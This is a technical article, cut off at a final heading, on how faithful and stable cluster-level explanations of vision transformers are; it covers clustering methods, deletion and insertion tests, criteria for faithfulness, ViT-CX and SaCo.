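# Faithfulness and stability of cluster-level explanations for vision transformers

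## How image tokens are grouped and scored, and what faithful and stable mean

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and processes all the vectors together to classify or describe the image. The vectors are called tokens, as in the language models the design comes from, where each token stands for a word or part of a word. A trained vision transformer outputs a class but no explanation for it. Researchers have therefore built many explanation methods, most of which produce a heat map with one value per pixel or per square.

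In a cluster-level explanation, an algorithm groups the network's internal vectors by similarity, and a second procedure gives each group an attribution score, a number for its contribution to the prediction. For an image that the network labels "duck", the result might be a beak cluster with a high score and a water cluster with a low one. This is easier to read than 196 separate values, but it may not be true of the network. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what a model computes, and stability is how little the explanation changes when nothing important has changed. Both terms cover several properties, and a method can have one of these properties without the rest.

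### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. The model cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which gives N = HW/P² patches. ViT-Base/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector that also has 768 entries. The two sizes match by coincidence, since the Large version of the model uses vectors with 1,024 entries. These vectors are called patch tokens, and they keep that name at every later layer, although their contents change.

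A patch token doesn't indicate where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. In a test with five labelled images per class, removing the position vectors lowered ViT-Base/16's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from about 64% to about 61%. The model also puts an extra vector called the CLS token (short for "class") at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image.

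All 197 vectors pass through 12 blocks, and each block has two stages. In the self-attention stage the model computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, and the results fix how much of every other token's value flows into this one:

$$\text{SA}(z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) v$$

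The softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with vectors of length 64, and joins their outputs. In the second stage, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Each stage adds its result to the existing token. After the twelfth block, a classifier uses only the CLS token. Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two designs work about equally well when each has a suitable learning rate.

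This architecture is hard to explain for two reasons. First, attention connects all tokens from the first block on, so a patch token in block 10 may contain information from anywhere in the image. Its grid position is only a rough guide to what it holds. For example, a cluster of late tokens that covers the beak on a map can carry information about the water. Second, when the classifier reads only the CLS token, a patch token can influence the class only through attention in a later block. Deleting all 196 patch tokens after block 12 does not change the class score. The effect of removing a cluster therefore depends on the layer at which it is removed, and a score means little unless that layer is reported.

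### Building a cluster-level explanation

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) reduced a family of earlier methods to two steps, finding the groups (called "concepts" in the paper) and then scoring them. In practice, the analyst makes a few more decisions.

One choice is the layer, which splits the network $f$ into a part $h$ that runs from the image to that layer and a part $g$ that runs from there to the output, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. In tests on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design that slides small filters over the image), Fel and colleagues got better groups and better scores from late layers than from early ones, and they recommend the layer just before the classifier. Applying this advice unchanged to a vision transformer seems unwise, given what happens to patch tokens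 after the last block.

The token vectors from one image form a matrix of 196 rows and 768 columns, and those from a thousand images form 196,000 rows. Clusters from a single image can follow its contents closely, but they have no counterpart in the next image. Clustering many images together allows comparison across a dataset, but the clusters fit each image less well. An analyst can cluster the columns instead of the rows, since each column forms a small map of the image when its values are placed back on the 14 by 14 grid.

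The clustering algorithm then groups the vectors, and a scoring procedure gives each cluster an attribution score. The procedure usually takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the cluster's strength, removes the cluster and records the change in the class score, or removes many random combinations of clusters and averages the results. Finally, the analyst colours the grid by cluster, enlarges it to the size of the image and prints the scores beside it, or shows the image crops in which a cluster is strongest.

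Clustering cannot replace scoring, because an algorithm that groups vectors by similarity never uses the class score. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, where a "grass" group may be essential for describing the network's activations but irrelevant to the label. They also separate scores for a whole class from scores for one image. In their study of the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the samples. Where the leading concept was instead a pile of round, yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly, which an average over the class would hide.

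### K-means and its relatives

The simplest clustering algorithm in common use is k-means. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the token vectors and $k$ the number of clusters, which the analyst has to fix in advance. K-means looks for $k$ centroids $d_1, \dots, d_k$ and an assignment $c(i)$ of every token to one of them that minimise the total squared distance:

$$\min_{d_1,\dots,d_k,\,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - d_{c(i)} \rVert_2^2$$

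The usual procedure starts from random centroids, then alternates between assigning each token to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its tokens. Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure converges. However, it may not find the best solution, and a different random start may partition the same tokens differently.

Several other methods solve a variant of this problem. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Let $D$ be a concept dictionary, a matrix with $k$ rows, each of which is a centroid or a direction, and let $Z$ be a matrix of codes with one row per token, which records how much of each dictionary entry goes into that token. Then all the methods look for

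$$A \approx ZD, \qquad \text{by minimising } \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with the $F$ stand for the root of the sum of all squared entries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out the methods this way for large vision models, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) does the same for DINO, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels. In the words of *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods "only differ in their constraints".

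| Method | Constraint | How it describes one token |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | As a member of exactly one cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The rows of D are orthogonal and have length 1 | As positive and negative amounts of every direction |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z and D have no negative entries | As a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |
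| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes Z from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | As a few active entries from a dictionary that is often large |

The constraint determines what an explanation can express. Under k-means, a token on the line where the beak meets the water belongs to one cluster or the other. NMF and sparse autoencoders can assign it partly to both, and "cluster" then means, more loosely, the tokens in which a given entry is strong. NMF requires activations without negative values, which the late layers of many convolutional networks produce. The token vectors of a vision transformer contain both positive and negative values, so Fel and colleagues used two modified versions, semi-NMF and convex NMF, in their 2025 comparison.

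Among the three methods that Fel and colleagues tested in 2023, those that reconstructed activations more accurately gave less repeatable concepts. The study used the last layer of three convolutional networks, with ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. On ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When the concepts were extracted repeatedly from different subsets of the images, the order reversed: the measured difference between results was 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. The other two networks gave the same two orderings. The study did not test transformers, and its reconstruction error does not measure how much of the class score remains when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

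### Deletion and insertion tests

The most direct way to find out whether a unit matters is ablation, which means removing or neutralising the unit and measuring how the output changes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this into the two tests that researchers now use most often on image explanations. Many earlier studies checked heat maps against boxes people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network may classify a car partly by the road under it, and a heat map that correctly marks the road would then lose points.

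The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image with no detail and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because an oval region restored on a plain canvas might lead the classifier to predict "balloon".

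For vision transformers, the natural unit is the patch. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382 on this difference, against 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.269 for attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. On the first removal order alone, where a smaller area is better, AGCAM narrowly ranks first, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

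The replacement value can even change how attribution methods rank under deletion. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Back to the Baseline* when they compared over 15 methods on ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 images, replacing the removed pixels with zeros, noise, a local average, shuffled pixels and other values. They observed the same on a vision transformer, and proved why it must happen for a linear model. If removal means setting a value to zero, the change in the score depends on the input value times its weight, so methods that estimate this product do best. If removal instead means adding uniform noise, the change depends only on the weight, and a different set of methods is optimal.

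The insertion test gave a steadier ranking, but for an unwelcome reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the area under its curve comes from images far from anything in the training data. An explanation therefore scores well by quickly bringing the network back to familiar inputs, rather than by identifying what mattered in the original image.

The same tests work with clusters as the units. Fel and colleagues set a concept's entry in the code to zero and pass the rebuilt vector through the rest of the network. Under k-means, a token's code has only one nonzero entry, so removing it leaves a vector of zeros, which may not resemble any token the network produces. An analyst can also drop the cluster's tokens from the sequence, which a transformer permits. In a late layer, this leaves some of their information in place because it has already spread to the remaining tokens. With five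 clusters, the curve has only five steps, so one change in the order changes the area under it a good deal.

### Three senses of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Their definition doesn't specify what to measure, and the term is used for three different properties.

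**Predictive faithfulness** is how well someone can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. The usual test is to train a simple second model on the explanations, such as the cluster strengths in each image, and count how often its output matches the vision transformer's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar test for language models. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

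**Causal faithfulness** is how well the attribution scores match the effects of ablation. This sounds like a single quantity, but the literature has many formulas for it. Write $s(x)$ for the class score on input $x$. Infidelity draws random perturbations $I$, uses the attribution vector $\phi$ to forecast the resulting drop in the score, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \operatorname{mean}_{I}\,\bigl(\Delta_I - \phi \cdot I\bigr)^2,$$

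where $\phi \cdot I$ is the forecast and $\Delta_I$ is the real drop, the score on $x$ minus the score on the perturbed input $x - I$.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when the top-ranked units are removed. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those units are kept, so a lower value is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of these three can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features. The score is 20 with all four present, and removing only feature 1 lowers it by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. With just two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

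| Attribution vector | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first under each criterion, even though the model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Someone must also decide what the explanation should assert, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results, and these choices should depend on the explanation's intended use. That seems right for criteria based only on a model's scores on altered inputs. Their analysis covers only such criteria, and they acknowledge that asking whether the model's computation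 runs through the features in the explanation involves a different standard of accuracy.

The other standard, **mechanistic faithfulness**, is whether the model's own computation uses the units in the explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model have the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's.

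Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a replacement model matches the original's outputs but computes them differently. The original model computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Olah trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, on data that repeated one point many times. The transcoder developed a unit that switched on for that point and produced the right output for it, although the original model has no such unit and treats the point like any other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar result in a model of Boolean logic, where the transcoders replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations and still matched the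 model's behaviour.

Olah also distinguishes between using a dictionary to describe the activations of one layer and using it to stand in for the computation. Only the second use can be wrong about the mechanism, because the first just describes what the vectors contain. A k-means cluster of patch tokens is a description in the same sense, so the claim that the network uses the cluster needs separate evidence.

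### Six tokens and two groupings

The following example shows how much the explanation can depend on the grouping. Suppose an image has six tokens, of which tokens 1 to 3 show a beak and tokens 4 to 6 show water. The model's class score is 4 if at least one beak token is present and 0 otherwise. In the dataset, the water tokens appear in every image of the class and in no other image.

Removing any single token changes nothing, because at least two beak tokens always remain. A heat map made from single removals is therefore blank. One run of the clustering algorithm might produce a beak cluster {1, 2, 3} and a water cluster {4, 5, 6}. Another run, with a different random start or number of clusters, could easily produce {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, because tokens 3 and 4 lie where the beak touches the water, and their vectors may be close after some blocks of attention.

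| Grouping | Cluster removed | Beak tokens left | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and water | {1, 2, 3} | none | 4 |
| Beak and water | {4, 5, 6} | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | {1, 2} | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | {3, 4} | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | {5, 6} | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

When the clusters are beak and water, the explanation is that the beak accounts for the whole score, but when they are mixed, the explanation is that nothing in the image matters. The model and the image are the same in both cases, and every number in the table is a correct ablation result.

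The standard criteria do not resolve the problem with the mixed grouping. Cluster {1, 2} has perfect sufficiency, because the score stays at 4 when everything else is removed, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because removing the cluster does not lower the score. The deletion test needs a ranking, but the three scores are all zero, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties. The normalised area is 0.50 if {5, 6} comes last and 0.83 otherwise.

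Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of this kind assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. That assumption fails here because the three beak tokens are substitutes. Removing one alone leaves the model's output unchanged, so each should score 0, but removing all three lowers the output by 4, so their scores should add up to 4. No list of six token scores can satisfy both conditions. If infidelity gives equal weight to these four removals, the best compromise is a score of 1 for each beak token, which is off by 1 for every removal.

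Removing clusters in combination helps somewhat. The Shapley value, which averages a unit's effect over all orders of removal, gives {1, 2} and {3, 4} a score of 2 each and {5, 6} a score of 0, so the result is no longer blank. But the clustering step put water token 4 in {3, 4}, which gets half the credit, and no scoring rule can remove it from that cluster.

The water cluster is misleading in another way, because its presence predicts the class perfectly even though ablating it has no effect. A second model whose only input was whether water is present would reproduce every output of the original model on this dataset.

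That gives a simple way to see that the three senses of faithfulness are independent. Consider three bad explanations of the six-token model:

| Explanation | Predictive | Causal | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water is the reason, with a score of 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Every token has a score of 0 | No | Yes, for single removals | No |
| The model reads token 3, with a score of 4 | No | No | Yes, as far as it goes |

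The water explanation recovers the output on every image in the dataset, although the model never uses water. The list of zeros matches all six single-token ablations, but an image with no beak yields the same six zeros, so the list doesn't show whether the output was 4 or 0. It also doesn't identify the three tokens the model uses. Token 3 is one of them, but removing it alone changes nothing, and an image without it may still score 4 because of token 1 or 2.

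The zeros might pass only because the test was weak. A complete list of effects, covering every combination of tokens, would also determine the output once the score of an empty image is known. With 196 tokens, that list has 2¹⁹⁶ entries, so real tests always use a sample. Even the complete list would not identify the mechanism. A network could compute "at least one beak token" by taking a maximum, or by multiplying three indicators of absence and subtracting the product from one. Every ablation of the input tokens gives the same result for both, but an explanation that describes the maximum would be wrong about how the multiplying network works.

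### Stability, and whether it belongs to faithfulness

Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, measure it by the overlap of the top-ranked tokens. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ tokens with the highest values for image $x$, and $x'$ is the perturbed image, the overlap is

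$$V_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\lvert T_k(x) \cap T_k(x') \rvert,$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Run stability is how well explanations agree when the input stays the same and the analyst reruns the method with another random seed or another sample of data. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) computes it as the average correlation among ten independently generated explanations. With clusters there is an extra step, because the numbering is arbitrary and someone has to match the clusters of one run to those of the next before comparing them.

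An explanation can be stable across runs but not under small changes to the image, or the reverse. A method that assigns each token to the nearer of two fixed centroids has no randomness, so its runs agree perfectly, but a token halfway between the centroids can switch clusters when the image changes slightly. Conversely, if k-means finds well-separated clusters from every start but different ones each time, its results vary with the seed even though small changes to the image move no token across a boundary.

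Authors disagree about how stability relates to faithfulness. Hu and colleagues define faithfulness as the combination of stability and completeness, where a complete explanation covers everything relevant to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar decisions would be unfaithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that robust explanations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, though it grants that the stability of interpretations may vary considerably with the criterion of faithfulness. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* treats stability and faithfulness as separate measures.

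It seems better to measure faithfulness and stability separately, since each can occur without the other. A method that returned the same heat map for every image would be perfectly stable on both counts and would explain nothing. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared a small vision transformer, explained by attention rollout, with two families of convolutional networks on 594 samples each. Mean stability was similar in all three, between 0.83 and 0.89, but the transformer's deletion area was less than half that of either convolutional family. Attention rollout needs attention weights, so the explanation method probably changed along with the network, which makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. Still, the comparison shows that explanations with similar stability can have very different deletion scores.

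An explanation can also be faithful without being stable, and this need not be a defect. Suppose the duck turns its head a little and the only visible part of the beak moves from token 1's patch to token 2's, while the class score stays at 4. A faithful token-level explanation has to change, because the model now relies on a different token, and it would score lower on a test of input stability as a result. A cluster-level explanation does not have to change, because the cluster {1, 2, 3} contains both tokens. This is one of the better arguments for using clusters as units.

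Changing the seed can still change the score of a token's cluster. If one run gives the beak and water clusters and the next gives the mixed ones, token 1's cluster scores 4 in one explanation and 0 in the other, and both scores are correct. Their average is 2, but removing tokens can never lower this model's output by 2.

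## ViT-CX: masks made by clustering the embedding maps of one image

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, IJCAI 2023) was an early attempt to explain vision transformers using clusters. Most explanation methods for these models then relied on attention weights, especially the weight the CLS token gives to each patch token. Xie and colleagues objected that this weight measures a token's importance to the CLS token and leaves out what the token contains. They built their explanation from the contents of the patch tokens and tested each part by masking the image.

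### From vector entries to masks

The method starts with the patch tokens that leave the self-attention stage of one block, usually the last. Xie and colleagues put each column of the token matrix back on the patch grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1. For ViT-B/16, this gives 768 masks. Multiplying the image by a mask keeps the pixels where the mask is near 1 and blackens those where it is near 0.

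Many of these masks look alike, so the next step merges similar ones. Agglomerative clustering starts with every mask in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the closest pair of clusters. The distance between two masks is one minus their cosine similarity, so masks with the same pattern have distance 0. Merging stops when no pair is closer than a threshold, which is 0.1 for ViT-B/16. The average of each cluster then becomes a new mask, giving 63 masks per image on average. The algorithm has no random start, so a rerun on the same image gives the same clusters.

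These clusters group vector entries rather than patches. Each cluster covers the whole image, strongly in some places and weakly in others, so every patch belongs to nearly every cluster to some degree. Clustering the patch tokens instead would divide the image into regions, and an analyst could point to a cluster for the beak. In ViT-CX, clustering mainly saves time. The method adds the weighted masks into a single heat map, so the user doesn't see the clusters.

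For ViT-B/16, ViT-CX also builds its masks from embeddings taken after the last self-attention stage, where the patch tokens can no longer affect the classification. The maps may still suggest good regions to test, and each test runs the whole network on a masked image. The results are evidence about those regions, but they cannot show that the network's computation uses the clusters.

Xie and colleagues justify the merging with a mean cosine similarity of 0.92 between the masks of an image, across the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rescaling makes every value non-negative, and two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would already have a similarity of about 0.75. A better argument is that merging does little harm. On DeiT-B, a variant of ViT-B with a different training procedure, it cut the number of masks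 from 768 to about 70 and the time per image from 8.2 seconds to 1.2. The deletion area improved from 0.232 to 0.211, while the insertion area fell slightly, from 0.810 to 0.802.

### Why a masked image can mislead

Scoring a mask simply by the class probability the network gives to the masked image can credit the wrong pixels. Xie and colleagues found an example in a goldfish photograph. When a mask kept the background and blacked out the fish, the probability of "goldfish" was still 0.973, against 0.998 for the full image, so the background would have received almost full credit. The blacked-out pixels had the outline of a goldfish.

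Their remedy is to add weak random noise, mostly where the mask is dark. Let $X$ be the image, $M$ the mask, $f_y$ the probability of class $y$, and $\epsilon = (1-M)Z$, where $Z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The corrected score is

$$s(M) = f_y(X \odot M + \epsilon) + \bigl[f_y(X) - f_y(X+\epsilon)\bigr],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The bracket adds back what the noise alone costs on the full image. For the background mask, the noise lowered the probability to 0.005, and the corrected score is 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. A mask that kept the fish went only from 0.994 to 0.993.

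The correction assumes that noise lowers the class score about as much on a masked image as on a full one. In the goldfish example, noise lowered it by 0.968 on the masked image and 0.007 on the full one. Xie and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the broken outline, but noise may also disturb the classification of a mostly black picture more easily. The formula would give 0.012 under either explanation.

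The difficulty is general, because a network trained on whole photographs treats a black, grey or noisy area as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16 by 16 patches and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image removed, most predictions had little to do with what remained. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring affected the predictions less, but it doesn't remove the information, since people could still roughly recognise fully blurred images.

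Picard and colleagues found that none of the common replacements both removes information and keeps the image close to natural ones. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even from an image containing only the replacement.

With a vision transformer, the analyst can remove a patch more cleanly by dropping its token before the first block and leaving the other tokens with their position vectors. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, it usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class. Blacking out the pixels harmed ViT-S more than dropping tokens did, but much less than it harmed ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping tokens for the same reason. ViT-CX can't drop tokens using its masks as they are, because a mask can have a fractional value such as 0.4 at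 a patch, while a token is either in the sequence or not.

The choice of replacement can also make explanations unstable. LIME removes random regions of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours. On ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under two colours agreed barely more than random regions would. In a removal test on the same network, random explanations did about as well as LIME's. On ViT-S, with regions removed by dropping tokens, LIME's explanations of the model itself did best, ahead of those from a copy trained with another seed.

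Some recent evaluations average results over several replacements for the removed pixels, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and blur. This makes the result depend less on any one replacement, but the average may still be distorted if each replacement distorts the test.

### Regions that each suffice

Causal overdetermination means that several parts of an image are each enough for the prediction, like the substitute beak tokens in the six-token example. Removing just one of them doesn't affect the prediction. ViT-CX scores a mask by what it keeps, so each sufficient region can receive a high score. But if nearly every mask scores close to 1, combining the masks creates a different problem.

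Without a correction, the heat value of a pixel $x$ is the sum of the scores of the $K$ masks, weighted by each mask's value at that pixel. Write each score as $s_i = \mu + \beta_i$, where $\mu$ is the mean score, and let $\rho(x)$ be the average mask value at $x$, called its coverage. Then

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i M_i(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu K \rho(x).$$

If all scores are close to 1, the $\beta_i$ are small and the second term dominates. The heat map then shows how often the masks cover each pixel. For example, suppose one pixel is covered by three masks, which score 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, and another pixel is covered by one mask, which scores 0.99. The first pixel's sum is 2.82 and the second's is 0.99, although the second pixel is in the mask with the highest score. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a dogsled whose uncorrected heat map looks almost the same as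 its coverage map.

ViT-CX therefore divides by the coverage:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{S(x)}{\rho(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i \frac{M_i(x)}{\rho(x)} + \mu K.$$

The last term is now the same for every pixel, and it disappears when the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the values become proportional to 0.94 and 0.99, which is the right order. RISE had used the same division to correct for its limited number of random masks. On DeiT-B, omitting the division from ViT-CX raised the deletion area from 0.211 to 0.303 and lowered the insertion area from 0.802 to 0.727. Scoring without the noise correction worsened both scores slightly less, to 0.281 and 0.742.

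Xie and colleagues estimate how common overdetermination is by counting images whose masks have a mean score above 0.9. On ViT-B/16, these made up 20.95% of the ImageNet validation set. The true share may be lower because the masks are soft. A mask with intermediate values over the object dims it without removing it, so a high score from such a mask doesn't show that a small region is enough.

The final map also can't show that an image was overdetermined. Suppose an image has regions A, B and C, and four masks keep A alone, B alone, A and B together, and C alone. If either A or B is enough on its own, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the network needs both, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

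| Network | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Needs both A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The two heat maps are identical, even though covering A would leave the first network's output unchanged and reduce the second's to zero. The separate mask scores would show the difference, so in this case an explanation that kept its clusters visible would be more informative than the heat map.

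### Deletion and insertion results

Xie and colleagues tested ViT-CX on ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and Swin-B, using 5,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They compared ViT-CX with eleven other methods: five based on attention, three on masks and three on gradients. The attention methods do not apply to Swin-B, which computes attention within local windows and has no CLS token.

| Model | Deletion, ViT-CX (low is better) | Deletion, best other | Insertion, ViT-CX (high is better) | Insertion, best other |
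|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.161 | 0.174 (SmoothGrad) | 0.620 | 0.581 (RISE) |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.211 | 0.231 (SmoothGrad) | 0.802 | 0.801 (Occlusion) |
| Swin-B | 0.271 | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) | 0.761 | 0.752 (Occlusion) |

ViT-CX came first in all six comparisons, though its lead in insertion on DeiT-B was negligible. The runners-up on one test were often weak on the other. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came second in deletion on ViT-B/16 but had one of the worst insertion areas, 0.438. Occlusion nearly matched ViT-CX in insertion on DeiT-B, but its deletion area was 0.380. TAM, an attention-based method, was the most balanced of the other methods, with a deletion area of 0.180 and an insertion area of 0.556 on ViT-B/16, and 0.240 and 0.747 on DeiT-B.

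The insertion result deserves some caution, because ViT-CX chooses its regions by running the network on partly blackened images and the test also uses partly empty ones. A method that selects regions the network recognises on a bare background should do well there. Xie and colleagues also report a result that is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. On ViT-B/16, the brightest pixel fell inside the box people had drawn around the object in 86% of images, against 78% for the next best method.

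### SaCo: comparing groups of pixels one at a time

Deletion removes the less important pixels only after the more important ones have gone, so it never measures their effect separately. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a measure called SaCo (salience-guided faithfulness coefficient) that does. It sorts the pixels by attribution score, cuts them into $K$ groups of equal size, and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value while leaving the rest intact. Let $s(G_i)$ be the total attribution score of group $i$, with the highest group first, and $\Delta_i$ the drop in the class probability when that group is replaced. Then

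$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s(G_i) - s(G_j) & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -\bigl(s(G_i) - s(G_j)\bigr) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In every pair of groups, the one with the higher score should cause the larger drop. Each pair contributes the difference between its two scores, made negative if the order is wrong, so a mistake counts more when the scores are further apart. F is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum of the differences. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its two pairs contribute 3 and 5. The second has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller drop, so that pair contributes −2. This gives F = (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect ordering gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and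 random scores give 0 on average.

Wu and colleagues applied it to ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using ImageNet and two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Randomly generated heat maps scored near zero on all three datasets. On the older tests, they sometimes beat published methods, including Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT, because almost any order of removal looks good when the probability falls quickly. For a photograph of a linnet, the probability had already dropped by more than 0.9 with 30% of the pixels removed, whether the order came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or chance.

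No method scored close to 1. With ten groups on ImageNet, the best was Transformer-MM, which combines attention with gradients, at 0.46. Integrated Gradients, which was best on the older tests that remove the most important pixels first, scored 0.16. In a separate comparison of attention methods, the last layer's attention alone scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised this to 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer's attention instead raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. Gradients of the class score probably help because attention weights are the same for every class.

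The number of groups affects the ranking. ATTCAT came sixth with five groups, third with ten and second with twenty. SaCo also removes each group alone, which makes it weak on overdetermined images. In the six-token example, each removal causes a drop of zero, so every pair counts as correctly ordered and any explanation with unequal scores gets a perfect 1. Real drops are rarely exactly equal, but when all of them are tiny, noise decides which drop in a pair is larger, and SaCo ignores the size of the difference.

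Wu and colleagues did not include ViT-CX among the ten methods. They did include Transformer-MM, which ViT-CX had beaten on both deletion and insertion, but SaCo agrees only weakly with such tests (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.22), so that result doesn't establish how ViT-CX would score on SaCo. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) has since applied SaCo beyond classification, to a network that estimates a person's pulse from video. It defines the drop as the change in the network's own predicted waveform, so an explanation can be faithful to a wrong prediction.

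### ULTra: good segmentation without a prediction to explain

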